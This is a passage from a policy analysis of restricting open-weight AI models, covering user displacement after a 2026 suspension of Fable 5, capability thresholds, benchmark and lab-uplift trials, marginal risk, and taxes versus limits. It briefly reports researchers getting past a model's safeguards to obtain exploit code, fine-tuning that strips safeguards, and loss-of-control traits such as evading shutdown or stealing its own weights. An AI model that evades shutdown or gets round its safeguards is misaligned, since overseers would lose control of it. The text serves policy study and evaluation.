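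Malicious users also differ in how easily they can switch to another model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated attackers, who might steal a model's weights or train a copy on its outputs, from opportunists, who use whatever is easy to get. In Commey's model of a developer that withholds its weights, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate *λ*, so the share still without one after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for the scattered defenders who protect ordinary software. After one year, 61% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Opportunists have a rate close to zero, so nearly all of them would still be without one.

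Nobody has measured these rates, and Commey's are only illustrative. But the model shows how the same restriction can work against a teenager and fail against a foreign intelligence service. With a limit of one third, the restriction would prevent nearly all the harm from opportunists but increase the harm from sophisticated attackers. Total harm could rise or fall, depending on how much damage each group would do.

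### What programmers did when Fable 5 disappeared

The best evidence on how people react to losing a closed model comes from the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable three days earlier, along with Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. The company's other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable came back on 1 July. Users had no influence on when Fable was withdrawn or restored, so the episode is somewhat like an experiment.

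Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked 297 programmers who had used Fable during its first three days. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can add a line naming the model involved to a pull request (a proposed change to a program). Hua collected these lines from public projects on GitHub. While Fable was available, 82.3% of the group's Claude pull requests named it. During the suspension, 74.6% named Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best available model. Most of the work Hua could see therefore moved to another closed American model from the same company.

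Hua could see only part of the work, because a programmer who switched to GLM-5.2 would stop producing pull requests with a Claude line. Of the 253 programmers active during the suspension, only 84 produced any. Pull requests with a Claude line made up 6.7% of the group's total in the weeks before Fable's release, 16.5% in Fable's first three days, and 6.7% during the suspension. Since the share only returned to its earlier level, it is more likely that people tried the new model heavily for three days and then went back to their usual habits than that they left Claude in large numbers.

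Losing Fable also seems to have affected these programmers' work very little. They opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the release. Access to Fable raised the proportion accepted within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. Almost all pull requests were accepted, usually by the programmer who wrote them, so this is a weak test of quality. People have little reason to try an unfamiliar supplier if their current one has something nearly as good. These programmers would have had a much stronger reason to look elsewhere if the order had also covered Opus 4.8.

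Many didn't go back to Fable when it returned. In the first two weeks of July, only 26.9% of the group's Claude pull requests named it. But Fable was less attractive by then. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July and had to buy credits after that. A stricter safety filter blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also released a new model, Sonnet 5, the day before Fable returned.

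Companies that buy through Vercel's gateway show a similar pattern. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Fable's daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. The earlier customers had not necessarily left for good, because Fable had been on sale for only four days in June and newcomers over a whole month could easily outnumber them. The flat volume suggests that many early users sent Fable less work than before, but it doesn't show where that work went.

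### Whether users moved to GLM-5.2

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, argues in *Model Panic* that restrictions on American models merely redirect users. Its example is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released under a permissive licence within days of the order. Z.ai's founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". R Street gives no usage figures.

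*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post that uses data from the marketplace OpenRouter, does give figures, and concludes that GLM ate Anthropic's share. These are the shares of tokens that customers sent to each developer's models:

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
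| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Google and OpenAI | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

Anthropic's share fell 3.1 percentage points in the two weeks after Fable's release, while Z.ai's rose 6.7. Even if every token that Anthropic lost went to GLM, this would account for less than half of GLM's growth. The other four Chinese developers together lost 8.5 points, so the combined share of all five fell slightly, from 67.6% to 65.8%. Much of GLM's growth may therefore have come from people who were already using Chinese models. The listed shares add up to only about 95% in the last week, so changes of a point or two may not mean much, but the table shows no sign of a large, sudden shift from American models to Chinese ones.

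Anthropic's loss also looks smaller when compared with the week before Fable existed. Total traffic was growing, and Anthropic handled about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, up from roughly 4.6 trillion in the first week.

The daily figures are a better test of what caused GLM's rise. Z.ai already had a model on OpenRouter, GLM-5.1, which handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. If the order had pushed users to Z.ai, Z.ai's traffic should have risen at once. Instead it fell to 42 billion on the Saturday after the order, 36 billion on the Sunday and 50 billion on the Monday. It then jumped to 231 billion on Tuesday 16 June, when GLM-5.2 became available. GLM-5.1 may have been too weak to replace Fable, but the timing fits interest in the new model better than a search for a replacement for Fable.

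GLM-5.2 was attractive in its own right because it cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Many people were probably just trying it. In its first full week, the number of Vercel customers using it grew about 80-fold while its daily volume grew about 27-fold, a Vercel executive told CNBC, according to Quartz (2026). The average customer was therefore using only about a third as much as at launch.

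The movement to open models was also well under way before June. Open models handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in June, but DeepSeek accounted for 22.6 percentage points of this, and Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax together for only about six. Quartz reported that American companies on OpenRouter had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February. The share reached 58% in mid-July, two weeks after Fable returned, according to a Fortune article on Chinese models (2026). Both articles attribute the growth largely to price, as did the executives who spoke to Axios for *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

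Outside these marketplaces, Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, found much slower growth among its customers. Of those that paid for AI in July, 6.1% paid for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5% in January, according to a later report in Fortune (2026).

R Street is probably right that some people tried GLM-5.2 because they couldn't use Fable. But the claim that the order caused most of GLM-5.2's success has little support, and the model would have drawn many users from more expensive ones even if Fable had never gone offline.

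The nineteen-day suspension was too short to settle the argument about trust. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the order showed foreign governments and companies that Washington can cut off American AI overnight, which gives them good reason to choose models they can keep. They point out that within two days of the order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Rio can't have built it in two days, and Singapore's national model also uses Qwen, so some governments were already choosing open-weight models before the order, though it may have strengthened their case for doing so. Contracts and national AI projects take months or years to change, so any effect on them wouldn't appear in a few weeks of token counts.

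The order also shows how a restriction can prevent very little harm. The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it find software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could write the same code, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, which the order didn't cover. Anthropic had a stake in this finding because the order had cost it money. But if the finding is right, a criminal could get the same code from another model, and anyone who switched to a model with weaker safeguards could get other kinds of help more easily.

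### Hidden use at work and at home

Gomes makes a broader version of the displacement argument. If a government restricts open models without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western law. Use that somebody can now partly audit would then move to places where hardly anybody can audit it. If the government also provides an approved option, such as a monitored cloud service with subsidised access, he expects more people to stay, though those determined to avoid oversight will still leave. Gomes would rather allow open weights and build the safeguards into the chips that run them.

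As evidence, he cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, conducted between March and May 2025, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Gartner expects such use to cause security or compliance incidents at more than 40% of enterprises by 2030.

The survey is good evidence that some employees break workplace bans, but it doesn't show how many. A company with 10,000 employees counts towards the 69% even if its security chief only suspects that a few of them use a forbidden chatbot, so the ban might have stopped 95% of the staff or 5%. The survey also doesn't compare use before and after a ban. Some of these employees may have kept using the same tools, in which case the ban didn't push them to new ones. The tools are also public services, and many of the best known are closed models such as ChatGPT. A security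 team would find it harder to notice an employee running an open model on a laptop.

Gomes also cites chip smuggling. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This proves that some buyers evade export controls, but *s* depends on their share of total demand, which is unknown because there is no count of the chips that buyers wanted and never got.

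The Fable episode supports his point about alternatives, which is the most useful part of the argument. Anthropic's customers had a supervised alternative in Opus 4.8, and most of the work that Hua could observe moved to it.

Restrictions could strengthen the reasons people give for running models at home. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. They selected 134 posts and 2,270 comments for close reading from a much larger collection that ran from March 2023 to January 2025. Members valued privacy, room to experiment, and freedom from what they saw as censorship by commercial services. They also wanted a model that nobody could change or withdraw without warning.

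The people in the study want to avoid disruptions such as a sudden government order. But they are enthusiasts who had already chosen to run their own models, so their views are a poor guide to how many others would do the same. The study also found strong reasons to stay with a commercial service. Members complained that the software was confusing and took a long time to learn, and they admitted that closed models were better at some tasks, such as working in several languages. Someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet may accept a good deal of regulation rather than learn to use this software.

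### Bans on other digital services

Researchers have measured displacement more directly for other online services. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied the effects by comparing more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software version on a given day fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of their activity didn't change significantly.

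After the ban, Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, a system for anonymous browsing. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found that the VPN searches returned to normal once the ban ended. These figures cover all Italian internet users, and searching for a VPN isn't the same as using one, so neither study can give a value for *s*. Italians who did use a VPN to get around the ban reached the same ChatGPT as before, with the same safeguards, so they did not move to a more dangerous model.

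American laws on pornography provide a much better measurement. Since 2023, 25 states have required adult websites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub and some other large sites responded by blocking everyone in those states, while many others ignored the law. Brown, Davis and Pope, in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used records of individuals' browsing to find out what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the leading sites:

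| What happened | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never blocked anyone | 50 |
| Continued on blocked sites through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved from blocked sites to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

The blocks affected 50 hours of use. Of these, 60% continued as before through a VPN, 20% moved to less regulated sites and 20% stopped. If an hour on a site that ignores the law does the same harm as an hour on one that obeys it, the blocks reduced the harm from those 50 hours by a fifth. If it does twice as much, the harm did not change, and if it does three times as much, the harm rose by a fifth, from 50 units to 60. Even with *s* as low as 0.2, the blocks could therefore fail to reduce harm, because VPN use had cancelled most of their benefit.

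*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared Google searches in states that passed age-verification laws with an estimate of what would have happened without them. An earlier version, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, reported that after three months, searches for the main site that obeyed the law had fallen by 51%, while searches for the main one that didn't had risen by 48.1%. These figures don't show that nearly everyone who left the first site went to the second, because the two percentages have different starting points and searches don't measure time spent. Starting points also matter for claims about AI. GLM's 50-fold growth on Vercel's gateway in two weeks began from almost nothing.

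AI differs from these cases in ways that could make displacement larger or smaller. No VPN could get around the suspension of Fable, because Anthropic had switched it off worldwide. A ban on American hosts of Kimi K3 would be much easier to avoid, because customers could buy access to the same model from a host abroad and might only need to change an address and password in their software. A company with lawyers would be less willing to do this than someone browsing at home. A moderate tax should also displace fewer users than a ban, because the model would still be available at a slightly higher price.

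### Whether outlawing a model makes it harder to use

Supporters of a ban can accept that some people will evade it. MacCarthy argues that governments forbid many things that outlaws still do, including copyright infringement and distributing child sexual abuse images, and that gun bans have greatly improved public safety in many countries even though some criminals still have guns. He gives no figures for this. His main point is that evading a ban takes effort, because users have to find the weights and a machine that can run them, and American law can reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. An outlawed model would go underground, like stolen credit cards, and most companies and ordinary users would avoid it.

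MacCarthy would ban only models that had failed a safety assessment, which reverses the usual displacement problem. Suppose the banned model does 3 units of harm per unit of use and the legal alternatives do 1. The limit on *s* is then 3, and *s* can't be more than 1, so harm falls even if every user moves to an alternative. In that case, the harm from 100 units of use would fall from 300 units to 100. If 30 of those units of use stayed on the banned model in secret, the harm would still fall to 160. The ban would increase harm only if hidden use became far more harmful than open use had been, for instance because hosts had been catching most of the criminals.

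The displacement argument is therefore strongest when a government burdens a model with good safeguards and leaves models with worse safeguards alone. The June order came close to this, since Anthropic reports that CAISI's own researchers considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. The argument is weakest against a ban on a model that is more dangerous than any alternative available to its users.

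The extra effort that MacCarthy describes would matter most to opportunists. The r/LocalLLaMA study gives an idea of how much amateurs rely on the software, tests and advice that members share with each other. If a ban scared these volunteers away from a model, an unskilled criminal would have more trouble getting it to work. However, a model with a familiar design might still run on existing software, and a skilled group wouldn't need the help.

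A ban can also leave defenders further behind sophisticated attackers. In Commey's model, defenders such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software often take longer than these attackers to find a substitute for a withheld model. Commey compares controlled access, early access for selected defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each comes out best under some assumptions, and the results depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the unknown quantities.

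MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach foreign hosts and users, and he hopes that cooperation with China would close part of this gap. Until then, a ban would mainly stop people who lack the skill, money or foreign contacts to get around it. That could still prevent a lot of harm if the model would let these people do something they couldn't otherwise do, so the case for a ban depends on whether testers can identify such models.

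## How to tell which models have catastrophic capabilities

A catastrophic capability is one that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties or comparable damage. If officials want stricter rules for models with such capabilities, they have to identify those models before developers publish the weights. They could look at how much computation was used to train a model, how well it scores on benchmarks, or how much more people can do with its help.

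### How much help counts

Developers usually set the threshold for biological and chemical weapons by whom a model could help. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger safeguards, which it described as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. OpenAI's similar threshold, called High, covers models that could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat.

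Both thresholds concern novices because there are many of them and almost all would fail without help. A state weapons programme would gain less from a model because it already employs experts. But a trained biologist who has never worked on weapons needs less help than a novice, so models could make such a biologist dangerous before they make novices dangerous.

A model's help counts only if it goes beyond what the same person could get from a search engine or a textbook. How much that help matters depends on the other steps in the task. Suppose making a weapon takes five independent steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 3%. A model that raises the chance to 90% on one step raises the total to 6%, while one that raises it to 70% on every step raises the total to 17%. If the novice can't do one of the steps at all and the model doesn't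 help with it, the total stays at zero however much the model helps with the other four.

Cyberattacks need a different threshold because criminals already do a lot of damage with ordinary tools. A model that writes convincing phishing emails makes this slightly worse, but one that can break into well-defended networks from beginning to end without an expert could let a few people attack hundreds of hospitals or power companies at once. The US executive order of June 2026 also bases its threshold on hacking ability, directing officials to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal.

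In a loss of control, the model itself causes the harm by pursuing something its operators didn't intend and can't stop. Testers therefore look at what the model can do alone, such as work for long periods, obtain money and computing power, or evade shutdown. Publishing a model's weights makes some of this easier, because anyone can start a copy and tell it to keep itself running, whereas a closed model would have to steal its own weights before it could run elsewhere.

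Models with catastrophic capabilities are hard to distinguish from other models because many dangerous skills are also skills that customers pay for. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete more than 40% of hour-long software tasks by 2025, up from less than 5% in late 2023. This ability makes them more useful for programming but also harder to supervise.

### Three ways to draw the line

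| Measure | When officials can have the result | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training starts | Cheap and easy to check | Efficient training, small copies of large models, added tools |
| Benchmark scores | Days or weeks after testers get the model | Measures ability directly | Whether people can turn the answers into action |
| Trials with people | Months later | Measures the help itself | Newer models, skilled attackers, small effects |

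### What training computation misses

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the thresholds in American laws and bills are mostly ten times higher. Among models trained in the same year with similar methods, those trained with more computation are usually more capable. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times the size of others. They consider size an imperfect measure of risk, but differences that large are still informative.

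A fixed compute threshold gets worse with time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. It also misses small models that learn from large ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek took a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on about 800,000 examples made with its R1 model, which is nearly a hundred times larger. The small model solved 55.5% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was probably far larger, solved 9.3%. By the usual rule of thumb, all of the small model's training, including Alibaba's original training of Qwen, took less than 10²⁴ operations, which is under a tenth of the EU's threshold.

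A government could add the large model's computation to the small model's total. But it would have to know which model the developer had copied, and a developer that secretly copied a rival's closed model would be unlikely to say so.

Copying doesn't always transfer the dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than expected from its general test scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason, though Moonshot denies that it distilled American models covertly. Whatever the reason, officials who judged K3's hacking ability by its size would have overestimated it.

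Regulators also can't tell what data a model was trained on from the amount of computation used to train it. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed texts on dangerous biology before training, which greatly reduced the model's knowledge of the subject. One such filter needed less than 1% of the computation used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another filtering method did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

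Specialised models cause the opposite problem, because a model trained on genetic sequences may be useful for designing a pathogen even though it is far smaller than a chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI therefore set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

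### What benchmark scores miss

A benchmark measures ability directly, so a small but dangerous model can't hide behind its size. The difficulty is in choosing the benchmark and the score. CAISI tested several models on two sets of hacking tasks, and the two sets ranked a pair of open models in opposite orders:

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% |

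A 45% threshold on CVE-Bench would flag Kimi K2 Thinking but not gpt-oss, while the same threshold on Cybench would do the reverse.

An average score can also hide the result that matters most. UK AISI and CAISI report that K3 scored 32% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The benchmark gives credit for intermediate stages, such as making the program crash. K3's entire score came from these stages, and it never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. A regulator concerned about attackers taking over computers should look at the final stage separately.

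The gap between answering questions and doing the work is wider in biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the AI testing organisation METR (2026). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet.

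That study was small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the coding tasks, typically one each. None of the participants had to do physical lab work.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

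The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74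 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the main comparison would probably not have detected an effect even if AI had doubled the success rate. With five successes in the internet group, about 13 people in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant.

One likely explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work takes practice, which fits with both groups rating YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. They reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right pieces, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29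 used the right pieces and the right method, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did.

Choosing the pieces is pure computer work, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore fairly reassuring about mid-2025 models but much less so about current ones. Given the usual lag, the best open models had probably caught up with the trial's models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026.

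Trials with people will always have this problem, because recruiting volunteers and running a laboratory takes longer than releasing a new model. They also tend to test non-experts, who are the wrong people to study. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable. Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with experts in a laboratory.

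Officials could use the cheap measures to decide which models need the expensive ones. Computation would identify the large models, a short set of benchmarks would identify capable small ones, and only models that did well on the benchmarks would need a trial with people.

### Testing the version an attacker would use

A test of an open model has to cover what attackers could turn it into, starting with a version without safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only make removing them more laborious.

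Attackers can also add abilities by training the model further on a particular subject or connecting it to a web browser and specialist software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that such tools can make a system more capable than the model alone, and can produce help that the model alone would refuse to give. A model that looks safe in a chat window may therefore be unsafe as part of such a system.

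Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI deliberately trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). For biology, OpenAI trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on security puzzles that require breaking into a system. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which was below the High threshold. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

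This is a much better test than asking the published model dangerous questions and counting refusals. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result shows only what its staff could achieve with the tools of 2025. People will be able to combine gpt-oss with better tools for as long as copies exist. A regulator should therefore leave a margin. For example, if a score of 60 would be dangerous and new tools typically add 15 points within a year, a model whose altered version scores 50 in testing shouldn't pass.

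Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. In AISI's July 2026 tests, a full attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. A low success rate is less reassuring for such a cheap model, although each failed attempt on a real network might alert the defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

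### What recent tests of open models found

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested whether K3 could attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. On average, K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. If K3 did equally well against real companies with similar networks, an attacker who tried ten of them would have about a 65% chance of completing the attack on at least one. But the simulation started with the attacker already inside the network, and nobody was defending it.

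The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. They didn't need to do this for K3, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

The security company Irregular got similar results when it separately tested K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model the company had seen solve any of its multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025 no publicly evaluated model could solve one, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. K3 failed at Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve finding new flaws in real software, though it made some progress on them.

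Moonshot released a stronger model, K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with better security. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that, on a network with basic protections such as antivirus software, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos 5 in two. That difference is too small to be meaningful. K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version once. Neither model could complete the attack on the hardest network.

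Mythos 5 is one of the two models the Commerce Department restricted in June 2026. Five months later, anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which was about as good at these attacks. K3.1 Pro has therefore matched the large jump closed models made in the spring, at least on these networks. AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has stayed about the same.

K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). At that price, a thousand would cost about $42,000. Whether this amounts to a catastrophic capability depends on how many real networks are as weak as the simulated ones, and on whether attackers can get into them. If a thousand small companies each lost a week's work, the damage would be very expensive but less severe than a power grid failure.

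All these tests of Kimi models measured hacking ability, and AISI warned in July against inferring other abilities from its results. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for biological abilities, but gpt-oss is a much weaker model. Officials could therefore have good evidence of how well K3.1 Pro can hack without knowing whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

### Marginal risk as a calculation

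A model may have a dangerous ability and still add little danger, because attackers already have something as good. Marginal risk is the difference the release makes:

*Marginal risk = (p₁ − p₀) × D*

Here *p₁* is the probability of serious misuse in a given year if the developer publishes the model, *p₀* is the probability if it doesn't, and *D* is the damage.

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is far better at helping people make a pathogen than anything already public. A year later, another developer wants to publish a model of the same ability that is slightly easier to use. With invented figures, the calculation might be:

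| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the release | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| Probability with the release | 0.50% | 0.51% |
| Damage | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Marginal risk per year | $2 billion | $50 million |

The two models would get the same score on any test of ability, but publishing the first is 40 times as risky. If each brought its users $300 million of benefits a year, the government should stop the first from being published. If it failed to do so, it should allow the second.

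This works only if the existing model is as useful to an attacker as the new one. A closed model with good safeguards is less useful to an attacker than an open one, even if it gets the same score. K3 also isn't equivalent to a laptop-sized model with the same dangerous ability, because far more people have a laptop than a server that can run K3. A release that would be dangerous in June may be less dangerous in December if defenders have fixed the relevant flaws by then, and AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for them to prepare.

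Nobody knows the true probabilities, but trials with people can help estimate how much a model changes them. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies novices' success in the laboratory by 1.4. If the yearly probability is 0.1% without AI and rises in proportion to that success, the marginal risk is about $210 million, with a plausible range from below zero to $810 million. Even the largest trial therefore can't show whether such a model would exceed a limit of, say, $300 million. The estimate also leaves out anyone who attempts an attack only because a model has made it look possible.

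### How each release can lower the bar for the next

The main objection to marginal risk is that developers can reach a dangerous level in small steps. Suppose a government allows any release with a marginal risk below $300 million a year. Ten developers each release a model slightly better than the last, and each release raises the probability of misuse by 0.05 percentage points. Each adds $250 million of risk, so all ten pass. Together they add $2.5 billion, so the government would have blocked the tenth model if it had been released first.

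Ten small increases in risk might still be worthwhile if each brought enough benefits, but a limit on marginal risk doesn't take benefits into account. It also gives developers a reason to wait for someone else to release first.

If two companies have equally dangerous models, each can argue that its own release will add no danger because the other is about to publish. A government that accepted both arguments would allow two releases that it could have prevented. The argument is stronger if the rival is abroad and beyond the government's reach, but then it shows only that the danger will come later anyway. In the example of the first model, a six-month delay would still avoid about $1 billion of expected damage.

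The government could instead compare every model with what was available on a fixed date. This would prevent the slow drift, but once a dangerous model is public, the government would pointlessly block equivalent ones, depriving users of a valuable tool while barely hindering attackers. A limit on the total increase since that date would allow some small increases. With a total limit of $1 billion, the first four releases in the example would pass and the fifth would fail. But foreign releases would also count toward the limit, so domestic developers could lose the right to publish because of models they didn't develop.

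OpenAI tested gpt-oss against both a fixed standard, staying below the High threshold, and a marginal one, adding little to what other open models can do. The model passed both, so OpenAI didn't have to choose between them. If an American developer had a model that hacks as well as K3.1 Pro, the result of the marginal test would depend on the date. Releasing the model would be a large step beyond the open models of June 2026, but would add very little to those of December.

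## What rules should apply to models with catastrophic capabilities

If testers find that a model has a catastrophic capability, or can't rule one out, a government can charge the developer for publishing the weights, or it can forbid or delay publication. Economists have debated this choice between prices and limits for half a century, mostly as it applies to pollution.

### Why a limit can be safer than a tax

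Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a tax and a limit are equivalent when a government knows everything. A tax that leads a factory to emit ten tonnes of waste has the same effect as a ten-tonne limit. The two differ when officials misjudge the factory's costs. If cleaning up costs more than they expected, a taxed factory pays the tax and emits more than they wanted, while a factory under a limit still emits ten tonnes, whatever that costs.

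The better rule depends on how steeply the damage rises. One of Weitzman's examples is a river on the point of becoming unfit for swimming. A little more pollution makes a great difference there, so officials should fix the amount. If every tonne does about the same damage, they should charge for the damage and let the factory, which knows its own costs, decide how much to emit. Weitzman's formula, rewritten for pollution, is

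*Advantage of a tax over a limit = σ²(c − b) / 2c²*

*c* is how fast the cost of cutting one more tonne rises as the factory cuts, *b* is how fast the damage from one more tonne rises with pollution, and *σ* is the typical size of the officials' error about the cost. Suppose *c* is $1, *b* is $3, and cutting a tonne turns out to cost $2 more than officials expected. Ideally, the factory would emit half a tonne more than planned. It emits two tonnes more under a tax and no more under a limit, so the limit comes closer to the ideal. By the formula, the limit's advantage is $4.

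Uncertainty about the damage is a weak argument for a limit. It usually makes a limit and a charge worse by the same amount, so it doesn't appear in the formula. The stronger argument is that damage can rise very steeply while officials don't know how a developer will respond to a charge. They can't see what publication is worth to the developer, and if they guess too low, the developer pays and publishes.

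Open weights strengthen the case for a limit in other ways. Weitzman notes that the choice between a tax and a limit wouldn't matter if planners could adjust continually and firms responded at once. Officials who set a tax on smoke too low can raise it next year, but a later tax can't bring back weights that people have already copied. Taxes also work best when there are many independent producers, because those that can reduce harm cheaply then reduce it most. Only a few companies train the most capable models. A tax is also at a disadvantage when officials can't measure the harm continuously but can run a pass-or-fail test.

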